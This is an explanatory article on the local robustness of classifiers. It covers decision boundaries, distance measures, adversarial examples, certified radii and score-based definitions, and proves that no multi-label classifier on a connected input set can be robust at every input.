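# Local robustness of classifiers, and why no classifier can be robust at every input

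## Classifiers, decision boundaries and small changes to the input

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a finite list. A spam filter has two labels, and a program that reads handwritten digits has ten. People who use a classifier usually want its label to stay the same when the input changes slightly, such as when a photograph has a little noise added. A classifier is locally robust at an example if it gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of that example. Engineers can often check this for one example at a time. But if the inputs form a connected set, no classifier that gives more than one label can be locally robust at every input. The label has to change somewhere, and the classifier is not robust at inputs right beside the change.

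### From an input to a label

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, as its input. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The lecture slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) describe a simple classifier that turns these numbers into ten scores, one for each class. A higher score counts in favour of its class. The classifier computes the scores using adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the scores are right on examples whose labels are already known. A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

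The classifier returns the class with the highest score. Many networks first apply softmax, a function that rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats the rescaled scores as probabilities and takes the largest. If an image gets raw scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship", softmax turns these into about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the label is "cat". If a slightly different image gets 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, the rescaled scores are about 0.42, 0.46 and 0.11, and the label is "dog". The label would also be "dog" if its rescaled score were 0.99, so someone who sees only the label cannot tell whether the scores were close.

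With two classes, a single score is enough. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement for a detector of malicious files, in which a continuous function gives each file a number and the label is "legitimate" if the number is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. *Supervised Classification* (2017) describes linear classifiers similarly: they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and taking the sign of the sum turns it into a classifier.

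### A classifier with one feature

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has one real-valued feature, x, and two labels, 0 and 1. The five training points are 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. They fitted a linear classifier to these points with the scikit-learn software library. The resulting classifier returns 1 if 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

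| Input x | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (training point) | −0.6474 | 0 |
| 0.3 (training point) | −0.3678 | 0 |
| 0.4 (training point) | −0.2746 | 0 |
| 0.69 | −0.0043 | 0 |
| 0.7 (training point) | 0.0050 | 1 |
| 1.0 (training point) | 0.2846 | 1 |

The rule classifies all five training points correctly. The label switches at 0.64735516 / 0.93198992, or about 0.6946. The training point 0.7 is only 0.0054 above this boundary, while the nearest training point below it, 0.4, is almost 0.3 away.

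A switch anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7 would have labelled the five points correctly, and the fitting procedure happened to put it near the top of that gap. So the input 0.69 gets label 0 although it is much closer to the training point at 0.7 than to any training point of class 0. Whether that label is a mistake depends on what x measures, and can't be determined from the five points alone. A classifier can therefore label all its training data correctly and still have a switch very close to one of the training points.

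### Decision regions and decision boundaries

The inputs that share a label make up a decision region. In the one-feature example there are two regions, the numbers below the switch and the numbers from the switch upwards. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Bishop and Bishop, 2024) describes classification in general as dividing the input space into such regions, and calls the borders between them decision boundaries. With one feature, the boundary is one or more points. With two features it is typically a line or a curve, and with 3,072 features it is typically a surface of 3,071 dimensions, which separates regions in the same way.

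*Decision Boundaries*, a Princeton teaching page, notes that a region can consist of two or more parts that do not touch. So even if two images both get the label "cat", some of the images on the straight line between them can get another label.

Definitions of the decision boundary vary a little. The Princeton page describes it as the points where two or more categories tie. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines it as the union of the topological boundaries of all the classes, which means an input is on the boundary if inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close to it. The second definition suits questions of robustness better because it depends only on the labels.

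The two definitions are not always equivalent. Suppose a classifier has the score x² and returns 1 whenever the score is at least 0. The score equals the threshold at x = 0, but every input gets label 1, so there is no boundary.

An input on the boundary still gets a label. At the switching point of the one-feature classifier, the score is 0, so the label is 1. Within any positive distance of that point, however small, some inputs below it get label 0.

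### What counts as a small change

A distance between inputs gives "small" a precise meaning, and there are several possible distances. For example, an image of three grey pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might have the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90). Changing it to (0.23, 0.50, 0.86) raises the first pixel by 0.03, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 0.04.

Carlini and Wagner list three widely used distances, usually written ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any feature, here 0.04. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ0 distance is the number of changed features, here 2. With only one feature, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances both equal the absolute difference between the two values.

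The distances can disagree about which of two changes is smaller:

| New image, starting from (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) | Largest change | Euclidean length | Changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.23, 0.50, 0.86) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
| (0.30, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 3 |
| (0.20, 0.50, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The last change is the largest of the three by the first two measures and the smallest by the count of features. The measures disagree even more on a real image. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of the small colour image by 0.01 gives a Euclidean length of about 0.55, the same as shifting a single number by 0.55. Most people would miss the first change but might well notice the second. A claim that a classifier tolerates changes "up to 0.5" therefore has no definite meaning without the distance measure and the scale of the features.

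The right distance depends partly on the application. Biggio and colleagues want it to reflect how hard it is to alter the input, so for spam they suggest counting the words that a spammer can change without spoiling the message. For images, a small distance is meant to indicate that two pictures look the same to a person, but Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measures this perfectly. For example, moving a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance under all three measures, though a viewer would hardly see a difference.

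### The discovery of adversarial examples

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that accurate image classifiers could mislabel images almost identical to ones they labelled correctly. The team started from a correctly labelled image, picked a wrong label, and used an optimisation procedure to search for the change of smallest Euclidean length that would produce the wrong label. The procedure is approximate, so it may not find the smallest change, but for every network and every image they tried, it found one that was hard to see. In one set of photographs altered to fool AlexNet, the network labelled every picture as an ostrich. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

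The idea already had a history in security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work from 2004 on spam filters, in which a few well-chosen changes of wording got a message past a linear classifier while keeping the message readable. In a paper that also first appeared in 2013, Biggio and colleagues evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. In security, an attacker is part of the problem from the start, because a detector is useless if a criminal can alter a file slightly so that it still does harm but gets the label "legitimate".

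The findings on images also raised concerns about safety. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green changes the label from a red traffic light to a green one. They admit that the example is arguably artificial, but a car that acted on that label with no fallback could drive through a red light. Research on the phenomenon continues in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which credits its first empirical observation to Szegedy's team.

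Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes to an input cause far more errors than random noise of the same size. They trained three small networks on images of handwritten digits, and the networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. They then altered each test image with a change computed for one particular network, with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and that network got every image wrong. With random noise of the same size, error rates were between 2.2% and 2.6%. In another test, they added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% right. The computed changes were much less effective on the other two networks, where they caused error rates between about 5% and 26%.

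The size of the change was about the same in both conditions, so its direction must account for the difference. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score from an image with 784 pixels, like the digits, and each pixel has a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. Someone who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 and lower every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01. This lowers the score by 0.001 per pixel, or 0.784 in total. If each pixel is instead raised or lowered by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves up or down by about 0.028. The worst-case change therefore moves the score about 28 times as far as a typical random change, although both change each pixel by 0.01.

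Deep networks are not linear, so the sum is less simple for them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that linear classifiers have the same weakness. A test with random noise can show how a classifier handles images from a grainy camera, but it is poor evidence about the worst input within the same distance.

### Gradual scores and abrupt labels

It is sensible to aim for a classifier whose score changes only slightly whenever the input changes slightly. In the one-feature classifier, a change to x changes the score by exactly 0.93198992 times as much, so a tiny change to the input always produces a tiny change in the score.

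Many neural networks also have a limit of this kind, though it can be very loose. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each of eight layers of AlexNet can magnify a change. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, an upper bound for the eight layers together, is roughly 790,000. The researchers warn that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. Developers can try to lower the bound during training.

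Labels cannot be improved in this way, because a label can only stay the same or switch to another. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) describes decision boundaries as the discontinuities of the classifier, the places where its output switches between 0 and 1. It adds that one could widen the boundary into a band across which the output rises gradually. But an output of 0.5 is a score, and a system that must either brake or drive on still has to turn it into a label. When x goes from 0.70 to 0.69 in the one-feature classifier, the score falls by less than 0.01, but the label changes from 1 to 0.

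## Stating the property at a chosen example

In the one-feature classifier, the training point 0.7 keeps its label if x rises by any amount and loses it if x falls by 0.01. So nobody can say whether the classifier is robust at that point without saying how large a change they mean. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put the size into the definition. A classifier F is locally robust at an example x with radius ε if

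for every input x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x)

The double bars stand for the chosen distance and the arrow means "implies". The formula means that every input x′ no further than ε from x gets the same label from F as x does. One counterexample refutes this, but finding a million inputs with the same label does not prove it, because the neighbourhood usually contains infinitely many others.

### The same property as a distance

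One can measure how far x is from the decision boundary instead of fixing a radius. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this distance the maximal safe radius. The classifier is locally robust at x if this distance is greater than ε, and it is not robust there if it is less than ε.

To see why, suppose that some x′ within ε of x has a different label. The label must switch at least once on the straight line from x to x′, and the first switch is at a boundary point. That point is no further from x than x′ is, so the boundary comes within ε of x. So if the boundary is more than ε away, every input within ε of x has the same label as x. Now suppose that the boundary comes closer than ε. Inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close to every boundary point, so two inputs within ε of x have different labels, and at least one of those labels differs from the label of x. If the distance is exactly ε,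 the result depends on the label of the boundary point itself.

For the one-feature classifier, with its switch at about 0.6946, the distances are easy to work out:

| Training point | Distance to the boundary | Robust at ε = 0.1? | Robust at ε = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.6946 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.3946 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2946 | yes | no |
| 0.7 | 0.0054 | no | no |
| 1.0 | 0.3054 | yes | yes |

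The classifier labels all five points correctly, but at a radius of 0.3 it is robust at only three of them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the exact distance as intractable to compute for neural networks, which is one reason people usually fix a radius and ask only whether the classifier is robust at that radius.

### Which examples to check

Standards bodies use the word "robustness" much more broadly. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that a draft of ISO/IEC 25059 defines it as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". No test could cover every circumstance, so a checkable claim has to specify the examples, the label to compare with, the neighbourhood and the radius.

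Developers usually check robustness at test data, the labelled inputs they did not use for training, so that others can reproduce and compare the share of examples that pass. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, checked small networks on 200 test images each, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A network trained in the ordinary way on pictures of clothing passed for three images (1.5%), and one trained on traffic signs passed for one. Slightly larger networks, trained in the same way, labelled 88% and 92% of unaltered test images correctly, so high accuracy on test data is weak evidence of robustness at the same examples.

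A test set mostly contains ordinary cases, but an engineer may care more about fifty pictures of red lights at dusk than about ten thousand pictures of empty road. The engineer can instead pick cases by hand where a wrong label would do harm. The share of these cases at which the classifier is robust depends on who chose them, however, and can't be used to estimate its robustness on other inputs.

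Another option is to check each input as it arrives while the classifier is in use. Leino and colleagues describe a routine that returns a label only if it can certify local robustness at the current input. This covers the inputs the classifier actually receives, which no list drawn up in advance can do. But the check has to be fast, and it has to run without knowing the correct label.

Some studies choose their examples from the training data. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks one property around each training point because of limitations in its verification program, Marabou. This is better than no check, but training fits the network to those points, so good results there may overstate its robustness.

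### The classifier's own label or the true one

The formula compares F(x′) with F(x), the classifier's own label for x, so it describes stability rather than correctness. Suppose a new measurement, x = 0.5, belongs to class 1. The one-feature classifier labels it 0, and the boundary is 0.1946 away, so the classifier is robust at this example with a radius of 0.1 even though its label is wrong. Similarly, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is robust at every picture with any radius, even though it mislabels pictures of dogs.

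Kwiatkowska and Zhang instead require every input in the neighbourhood to get the true label of the example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, keep the two ideas apart by calling a classifier "robust" at x if its label is constant and "astute" if the label is constant and correct. There is also a stricter comparison, in which each x′ has to get its own true label:

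| F(x′) must equal | What this establishes | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| F(x), the classifier's label for the example | stability | nothing beyond the classifier |
| the true label of x | stability and correctness at x | one true label per example |
| the true label of x′ | correctness throughout the neighbourhood | the true label of every input in it |

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that comparing with the classifier's own label for x is equivalent to comparing with the true label of each x′ if the classifier is right about x and all the altered images look alike to people. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) points out that a classifier that is correct on every input can still fail the test based on the true label of x. This happens whenever the true label changes within the neighbourhood, because the classifier is then right to change its answer.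 *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) observes that if the neighbourhood covers all inputs, the test based on the label of x favours a constant classifier, and only the comparison with the true label of each x′ still favours the correct one.

That last comparison is rarely practical because it requires a true label for every input in the neighbourhood. In operation, even the true label of x is missing, so only stability can be checked. On test data, accuracy and stability can both be measured, and it is best to report them separately. If a classifier is right on 90% of the examples and stable on 80%, it could be both right and stable on anywhere from 70% to 80%. Casadio and colleagues also prefer the classifier's own label when developers train for robustness. A penalty based on the true label combines accuracy and stability, so developers can no longer weigh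 one against the other.

### Which inputs count as neighbours

The usual neighbourhoods are norm balls, which contain all inputs within ε of the chosen example under one of the distances described earlier. They are easy to state and require no assumption about how the input comes to be changed. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03 lets each number in an image move up or down by up to 0.03, independently of the others.

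Many realistic changes are large in this sense. Adding 0.2 to all 3,072 numbers of a small colour image makes it brighter, and most people would still recognise what it shows, but the ℓ∞ distance is 0.2 and the Euclidean distance is about 11. A norm ball large enough to contain the brighter image would also contain a huge number of images whose pixels change in unrelated ways, and many of those would be unrecognisable.

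Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore describe a neighbourhood by the procedure that changes the image. The neighbourhood is the set of all images that a chosen type of change can produce within a chosen range of settings. A brightness change has one setting, the number added to every pixel, while a translation has two, the horizontal and vertical shifts in whole pixels. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give only 25 images, including the original, so a developer can run the classifier on all of them. One of their occlusion tests blackens a three-by-three-pixel square at the centre of the image.

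Such neighbourhoods fit the application better, but robustness within them doesn't cover changes outside the chosen type. A classifier that handles every brightness level may still fail if one corner of the picture gets darker. The distance to the boundary also no longer determines whether the classifier is robust, because the 25 shifted images can all share a label even when the boundary passes very close to one of them. The definition still works. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) states it for any region of inputs and one class, whose score must be strictly higher than every other score throughout the region.

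It also makes sense to leave out inputs that cannot occur. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, whatever the radius, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cut off values outside the valid range. Restricting the neighbourhood to meaningful images would be more useful, but they concede that a formal description of such images generally doesn't exist. A norm ball therefore includes a lot of meaningless noise. Requiring robustness across the whole ball is stricter than the application needs, and a classifier may fail because of an image that no camera would produce.

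### How large the radius should be

The best way to justify a particular radius is to look at what causes the changes. Wang and colleagues draw on a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that separates deliberate attacks from data corruption, such as blur, rain, snow and transmission errors. For corruption, the radius can be based on measurements of the equipment. Suppose that a camera adds independent, normally distributed noise to each of 3,072 values, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest change in an image is then almost always between 0.03 and 0.05, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 covers about 99.8% of noisy images. No finite radius covers all of them, so the claim should also state the percentage. Local robustness at that radius is a stricter requirement than the camera's noise justifies, because it covers even the worst combination of changes, which random noise hardly ever produces.

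When there is an attacker, the radius should follow from what the attacker can do, such as how many words a spammer can change and still get the message across. Whether the change is invisible is a weaker basis for choosing the radius, because someone who can upload any file, or who sticks tape on a road sign, doesn't need to hide the change.

Much research uses a customary radius. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A shared radius makes results comparable between laboratories, but a particular camera or attacker may exceed it. In nearly every image, the camera just described would change at least one pixel by almost that much or more.

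### The distance between classes as an upper limit

The data limit how large the radius ε can be. If a classifier is locally robust at two examples and gives them different labels, the examples must be more than 2ε apart. Leino and colleagues state this as a lemma, and the proof is short for the Euclidean and ℓ∞ distances. Suppose that the classifier is robust at x₁ and x₂, and that they are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is then within ε of both, so it must get the same label as each of them, which means that x₁ and x₂ have the same label.

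In the one-feature example, the closest training points of different classes are at 0.4 and 0.7. No classifier that labels both correctly can be robust at both with a radius of 0.15 or more. A classifier that switches class at 0.55 would be robust at both for any radius below 0.15, but the fitted classifier switches at 0.6946 and is robust at both only for radii below 0.0054.

Yang and colleagues measured these gaps on four image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs). For each training image, they searched for the nearest training image of another class, using the ℓ∞ distance.

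| Dataset | Customary radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual radius is below the ceiling in every row, though only slightly for SVHN. The team calculated the SVHN figure after removing three of 73,257 examples, including an image that appears twice with different labels. With such a pair in the data, the distance between classes is zero, and no classifier can be both right and robust at both copies. The team also removed a few duplicates and noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

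They also showed that a robust classifier exists whenever there is a gap between the classes. This classifier gives each input the label of the closest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an example moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays correct. However, finding the closest class requires measuring the distance to every possible image of each class, and a dataset contains only a sample of them.

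The existence of a robust classifier also does not mean that training can find one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of two-class problems, each of which has a classifier that is right and robust on all examples. A learning algorithm can reach 100% ordinary accuracy on every problem in the family. But when the label must also hold throughout the neighbourhood, no learning algorithm averages as much as 51%, which is hardly better than guessing. These problems are artificial, and the theorem does not show that photographs behave like them. It does mean that the table above cannot settle what developers should be able to achieve.

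A later paper, *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, by Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, argues that this ceiling is often too high. For each training image, they took its nearest neighbours from another class and found the blend, or weighted average, of those neighbours that was closest to the image. In CIFAR-10, half the smallest Euclidean distance between classes is 1.375, but the closest blend was 0.578 from an original image. Most of the blends they inspected were strongly blurred, with no clearly recognisable object. A classifier that is robust beyond 0.578 has to give at least one of these blends the same label as the original image.

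The same pattern appears in SVHN, for which the paper reports two different values, 0.255 and 0.525, both below half the distance between classes. For MNIST and a dataset of clothing pictures, the blends were further away than half this distance, so the older upper limit still applies.

The lemma rests on images with known labels, but this tighter limit rests on blends that have no labels and are judged unrecognisable by eye, which makes it weaker in that respect. If a blend still shows the original object, giving it the original label is correct and only requires a more complicated boundary. The limit also depends on rare cases, since only 132 blends in CIFAR-10, out of 450,000 pairings of an image with another class, were closer than 1.375. It is a good reason to doubt the use of a single radius for all examples, which Kienitz and colleagues themselves criticise, but it does little to rule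 out a larger radius at an example where no other class is near.

### When the true label changes inside the neighbourhood

If the radius is too large, a classifier can also fail by keeping the same label. For MNIST digits this is obvious at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, where every digit can be turned into the same uniform grey, but it also happens at much smaller radii. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied small changes that make a person see a different digit while the classifier keeps its original label, a failure they attribute to excessive invariance.

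One of the classifiers they tested was proven to give the correct label, for 87% of the MNIST test images, to the image and to everything within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. That radius is slightly above half the smallest distance between classes in the table. One member of the team took 50 random test digits and edited them by hand, staying within 0.4, to make them look like other digits. Forty people then labelled the results. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of these people agreed on a new digit. The classifier's labels matched the people's on 12% of the images.

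An automatic method was less effective. On 100 digits altered by a program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. Neither figure measures how the classifier would do on ordinary handwriting, since the team made the images to cause this error. The proof was mathematically correct and the classifier behaved as guaranteed, but the guarantee covered images whose label should have changed.

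Training for robustness lowered agreement with people. On the automatically altered digits that people read as a new digit, again within 0.4, a network without that training agreed with people 51% of the time, while a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 agreed 16% of the time. Agreement fell even in networks trained for radii below 0.1.

A smaller radius helps only up to a point, because the distance does not reliably reflect whether the true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch, a version with a pineapple in place of the bird, and a version with faint random noise. A classifier should ignore the noise and change its label for the pineapple, but both altered versions are equally far from the original in Euclidean distance, so no radius separates them. One cannot expect to fix this by finding a better distance. A distance that always put images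 with the same true label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

Even the usual radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, can be large enough to change an image's correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network within this radius and asked people to label the resulting images. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the attacked images. The network classified 74% of the test images correctly under attack. Some of the remaining 26% are therefore images that a person would also have labelled differently after the attack.

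This is consistent with the ceiling of 0.106 that Yang and colleagues give for CIFAR-10, more than three times the customary radius, because they measured distances only between photographs in the dataset. A radius greater than half the distance between classes means giving up correctness somewhere, but a smaller one can still be too large, since the nearest image that a person would label differently may not be in any dataset. The only direct check is to show people altered images from the edge of the neighbourhood and see whether they still agree with the label.

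### Definitions based on scores

Some researchers avoid labels altogether and limit how much the scores may change. Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions, each of which has to hold for every x′ within ε of x:

| Name | Condition at every x′ |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the true class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | the score of the true class is above a fixed value η |
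| Standard robustness | the scores differ from those at x by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | the scores differ from those at x by at most L times the distance from x to x′ |

Some of these properties imply others. Under Lipschitz robustness, the scores can differ by at most Lε, so standard robustness holds with δ = Lε. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, because it allows a sudden jump of size δ right next to x. If the scores add up to 1, strong classification robustness with η of at least 0.5 implies classification robustness, since no other class can score as high. With η = 0.35 it does not, because the true class could score 0.40 and another class 0.45.

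Between the definitions about labels and the definitions about changes in score there is no such relation. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads a digit as a 7, and they look at its score for 7 before and after a small change to the image:

| Score for 7 | Label afterwards | Classification robustness | Standard robustness with a small δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | 7 | holds | holds |
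| 85% → 45% | 9 | fails | fails |
| 51% → 91% | 7 | holds | fails |
| 51% → 49% | 9 | fails | holds |

The definitions disagree when the network is unsure about the original example. Casadio and colleagues argue that a rise in confidence from 51% to 91% caused by a little noise is a defect, but a drop from 51% to 49% on an ambiguous digit is not. Standard robustness treats both cases this way. They advise against the two definitions about labels where possible, because these assume that no example is close to a point where the true label changes. This is good advice for training a network, but it is less convincing for a system that acts on the label. If a machine sorts post by the digit, a drop to 49% will send the letter to a different town. When the output is a quantity instead of a label, only the definitions about changes in score apply.

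Stricter properties are also harder to verify. Marabou could not confirm Lipschitz robustness, with L = 10, for any of the 200 test images on any of the networks. The clothing network that Casadio and colleagues had trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness on all 200 images, though with a generous δ of 10, and classification robustness on only 34%. Lipschitz robustness is also the hardest of the four to interpret, because it requires deciding how much the scores may change per unit change in brightness.

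Even so, it is a weaker condition than its name suggests. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a function that returns x if x is rational and 0 otherwise. Around x = 0 the function meets the condition with L = 1 for every radius, since its value is never further from 0 than x is, but it is discontinuous at every other point. All four definitions compare each x′ only with the chosen example or a fixed requirement, never with another nearby point.

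A limit on how much the scores change guarantees a constant label if the confidence margin at the example is large enough. If no score changes by more than δ, the highest score can fall by at most δ and the second-highest can rise by at most δ, so the label stays the same if the margin is greater than 2δ. The picture that scored 0.66 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog" has a margin of 0.42, so it keeps its label if no score changes by more than 0.2. The slightly different picture that scored 0.46 for "dog" and 0.42 for "cat" has a margin of 0.04, so a change of just over 0.02 in each of those scores can switch its label to "cat".

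## Why the property cannot hold at every input

Local robustness describes a classifier at one example. Global robustness extends it directly by requiring one radius ε to work everywhere:

for all inputs x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x)

The formula is the same as before, but it must now hold for every input x, not just one chosen example. If the inputs form a connected set and the classifier F gives at least two labels, the condition fails for every positive ε. Leino and colleagues mention this in passing as obvious, and it follows from a short argument that uses no facts about neural networks.

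### A proof in small steps

If F gives two inputs u and v different labels, such as "cat" for one photograph and "dog" for another, we can divide the straight line from u to v into equal steps no longer than ε. This gives a chain of inputs p₀ = u, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ = v, each within ε of the next. Since u is labeled "cat" and v is not, the chain contains a first input pₖ whose label is not "cat". The input before it, pₖ₋₁, is labeled "cat". These two inputs are at most ε apart and have different labels, so F is not locally robust with radius ε at either of them.

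In the one-feature classifier with ε = 0.1, the chain from 0 to 1 is 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the label changes between 0.6 and 0.7. Two colour photographs with different labels can be connected in the same way. If their values lie between 0 and 1, the photographs differ by at most 1 in any value, so 32 steps are always enough at the customary ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Each image in the chain is a blend of the two photographs, and somewhere two consecutive images get different labels.

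If the straight line leaves the set of inputs, the argument also works with any unbroken path from u to v inside the set, because one can divide a curved path into finitely many steps of length at most ε.

The argument makes no assumption about how F computes its labels, so it applies to a network whose scores change very gradually and to one trained for robustness. It applies even to a classifier that labels every input correctly, because the correct label also has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog. But the proof does not establish where on the path the label changes. A half-and-half blend of two photographs may look like neither animal, so the inputs where robustness fails may be ones that nobody would submit.

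### Finding a violating pair by bisection

Checking the whole chain takes many steps if ε is small. Bisection is much faster. It starts with two inputs that have different labels, runs the classifier on their midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends still have different labels. For the one-feature classifier, starting from 0 and 1, this gives:

| Halving | Midpoint | Label | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
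| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0 | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | 1 | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |
| 6 | 0.70313 | 1 | 0.6875 to 0.70313 |
| 7 | 0.69531 | 1 | 0.6875 to 0.69531 |
| 8 | 0.69141 | 0 | 0.69141 to 0.69531 |
| 9 | 0.69336 | 0 | 0.69336 to 0.69531 |
| 10 | 0.69434 | 0 | 0.69434 to 0.69531 |

After ten halvings, the two ends are 1/1024 apart, which is less than 0.001, and they have different labels. This disproves global robustness at a radius of 0.001, and further halvings would disprove it at any smaller radius. The procedure also works with more than two classes. The midpoint replaces the first end if their labels match, and the second end otherwise.

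Bisection needs only the classifier's labels, so it works even when the weights are secret. For two colour photographs at a radius of 8/255, five halvings are enough, because 1/32 is slightly less than 8/255. Bisection finds one place where the label switches on the line between the photographs. The decision boundary may be much closer to either photograph in another direction, so bisection doesn't measure the distance from either one to the boundary.

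### The inputs that fail form a band

At a fixed radius ε, a classifier is not robust at any input closer than ε to its decision boundary. These inputs form a band that extends ε on both sides of the boundary, so robustness fails at more than a few exceptional inputs, even though the boundary itself is usually thin.

For the one-feature classifier, with its switch at about 0.6946, the band is easy to calculate:

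| Radius | Inputs that fail | Share of the interval from 0 to 1 | Training points that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6936 to 0.6956 | 0.2% | none |
| 0.1 | 0.5946 to 0.7946 | 20% | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3946 to 0.9946 | 60% | 0.4 and 0.7 |

Moving the point where the classifier switches classes would shift the band without removing or narrowing it. If the classifier switched at 0.55, the band at a radius of 0.1 would run from 0.45 to 0.65 and contain no training points.

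With 3,072 features, the band is a layer around a surface of 3,071 dimensions. Unlike a smooth surface, it has nonzero volume. How often real inputs fall into the band depends on the data and cannot be inferred from the band's volume, because real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values.

### A radius for each input, or one radius for all

Global robustness requires the same radius to work for every input. A weaker requirement lets the radius vary between inputs, as long as it is always positive. On a connected set, no classifier that assigns at least two labels can meet even this weaker requirement.

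Suppose that every input had some radius within which its label does not change. Let A be the set of inputs with the label "cat" and B the set of all other inputs. Every input in A then has a neighbourhood that lies entirely in A, and the same is true of B, so both sets are open. A set is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty open parts that do not overlap. If the inputs form a connected set, then A or B must be empty. The same reasoning works for every other label, so all inputs have the same label. In topological terms, a locally constant function on a connected set is constant.

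A classifier that assigns at least two labels therefore has at least one input where it is not robust at any radius. Every point on the decision boundary is such an input, and repeated bisection converges to one. The proof in small steps gives a weaker result, because the pair of inputs can be different for each ε.

If the inputs are not connected, every input can have a radius even though no single radius works for all of them. Suppose the one-feature classifier can receive any number except its exact switching point. Then every input has a radius equal to its distance from the missing point. But no single radius works for all inputs, because an input 0.0001 below the missing point has a differently labelled input just over 0.0001 away. The first proof still works because a step of length ε can cross the missing point, but the second proof does not.

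For a finite list of examples, the two requirements are equivalent, because if each example has some positive radius, the smallest of these radii works for the whole list. For the five training points of the one-feature classifier, any radius below 0.0054 works.

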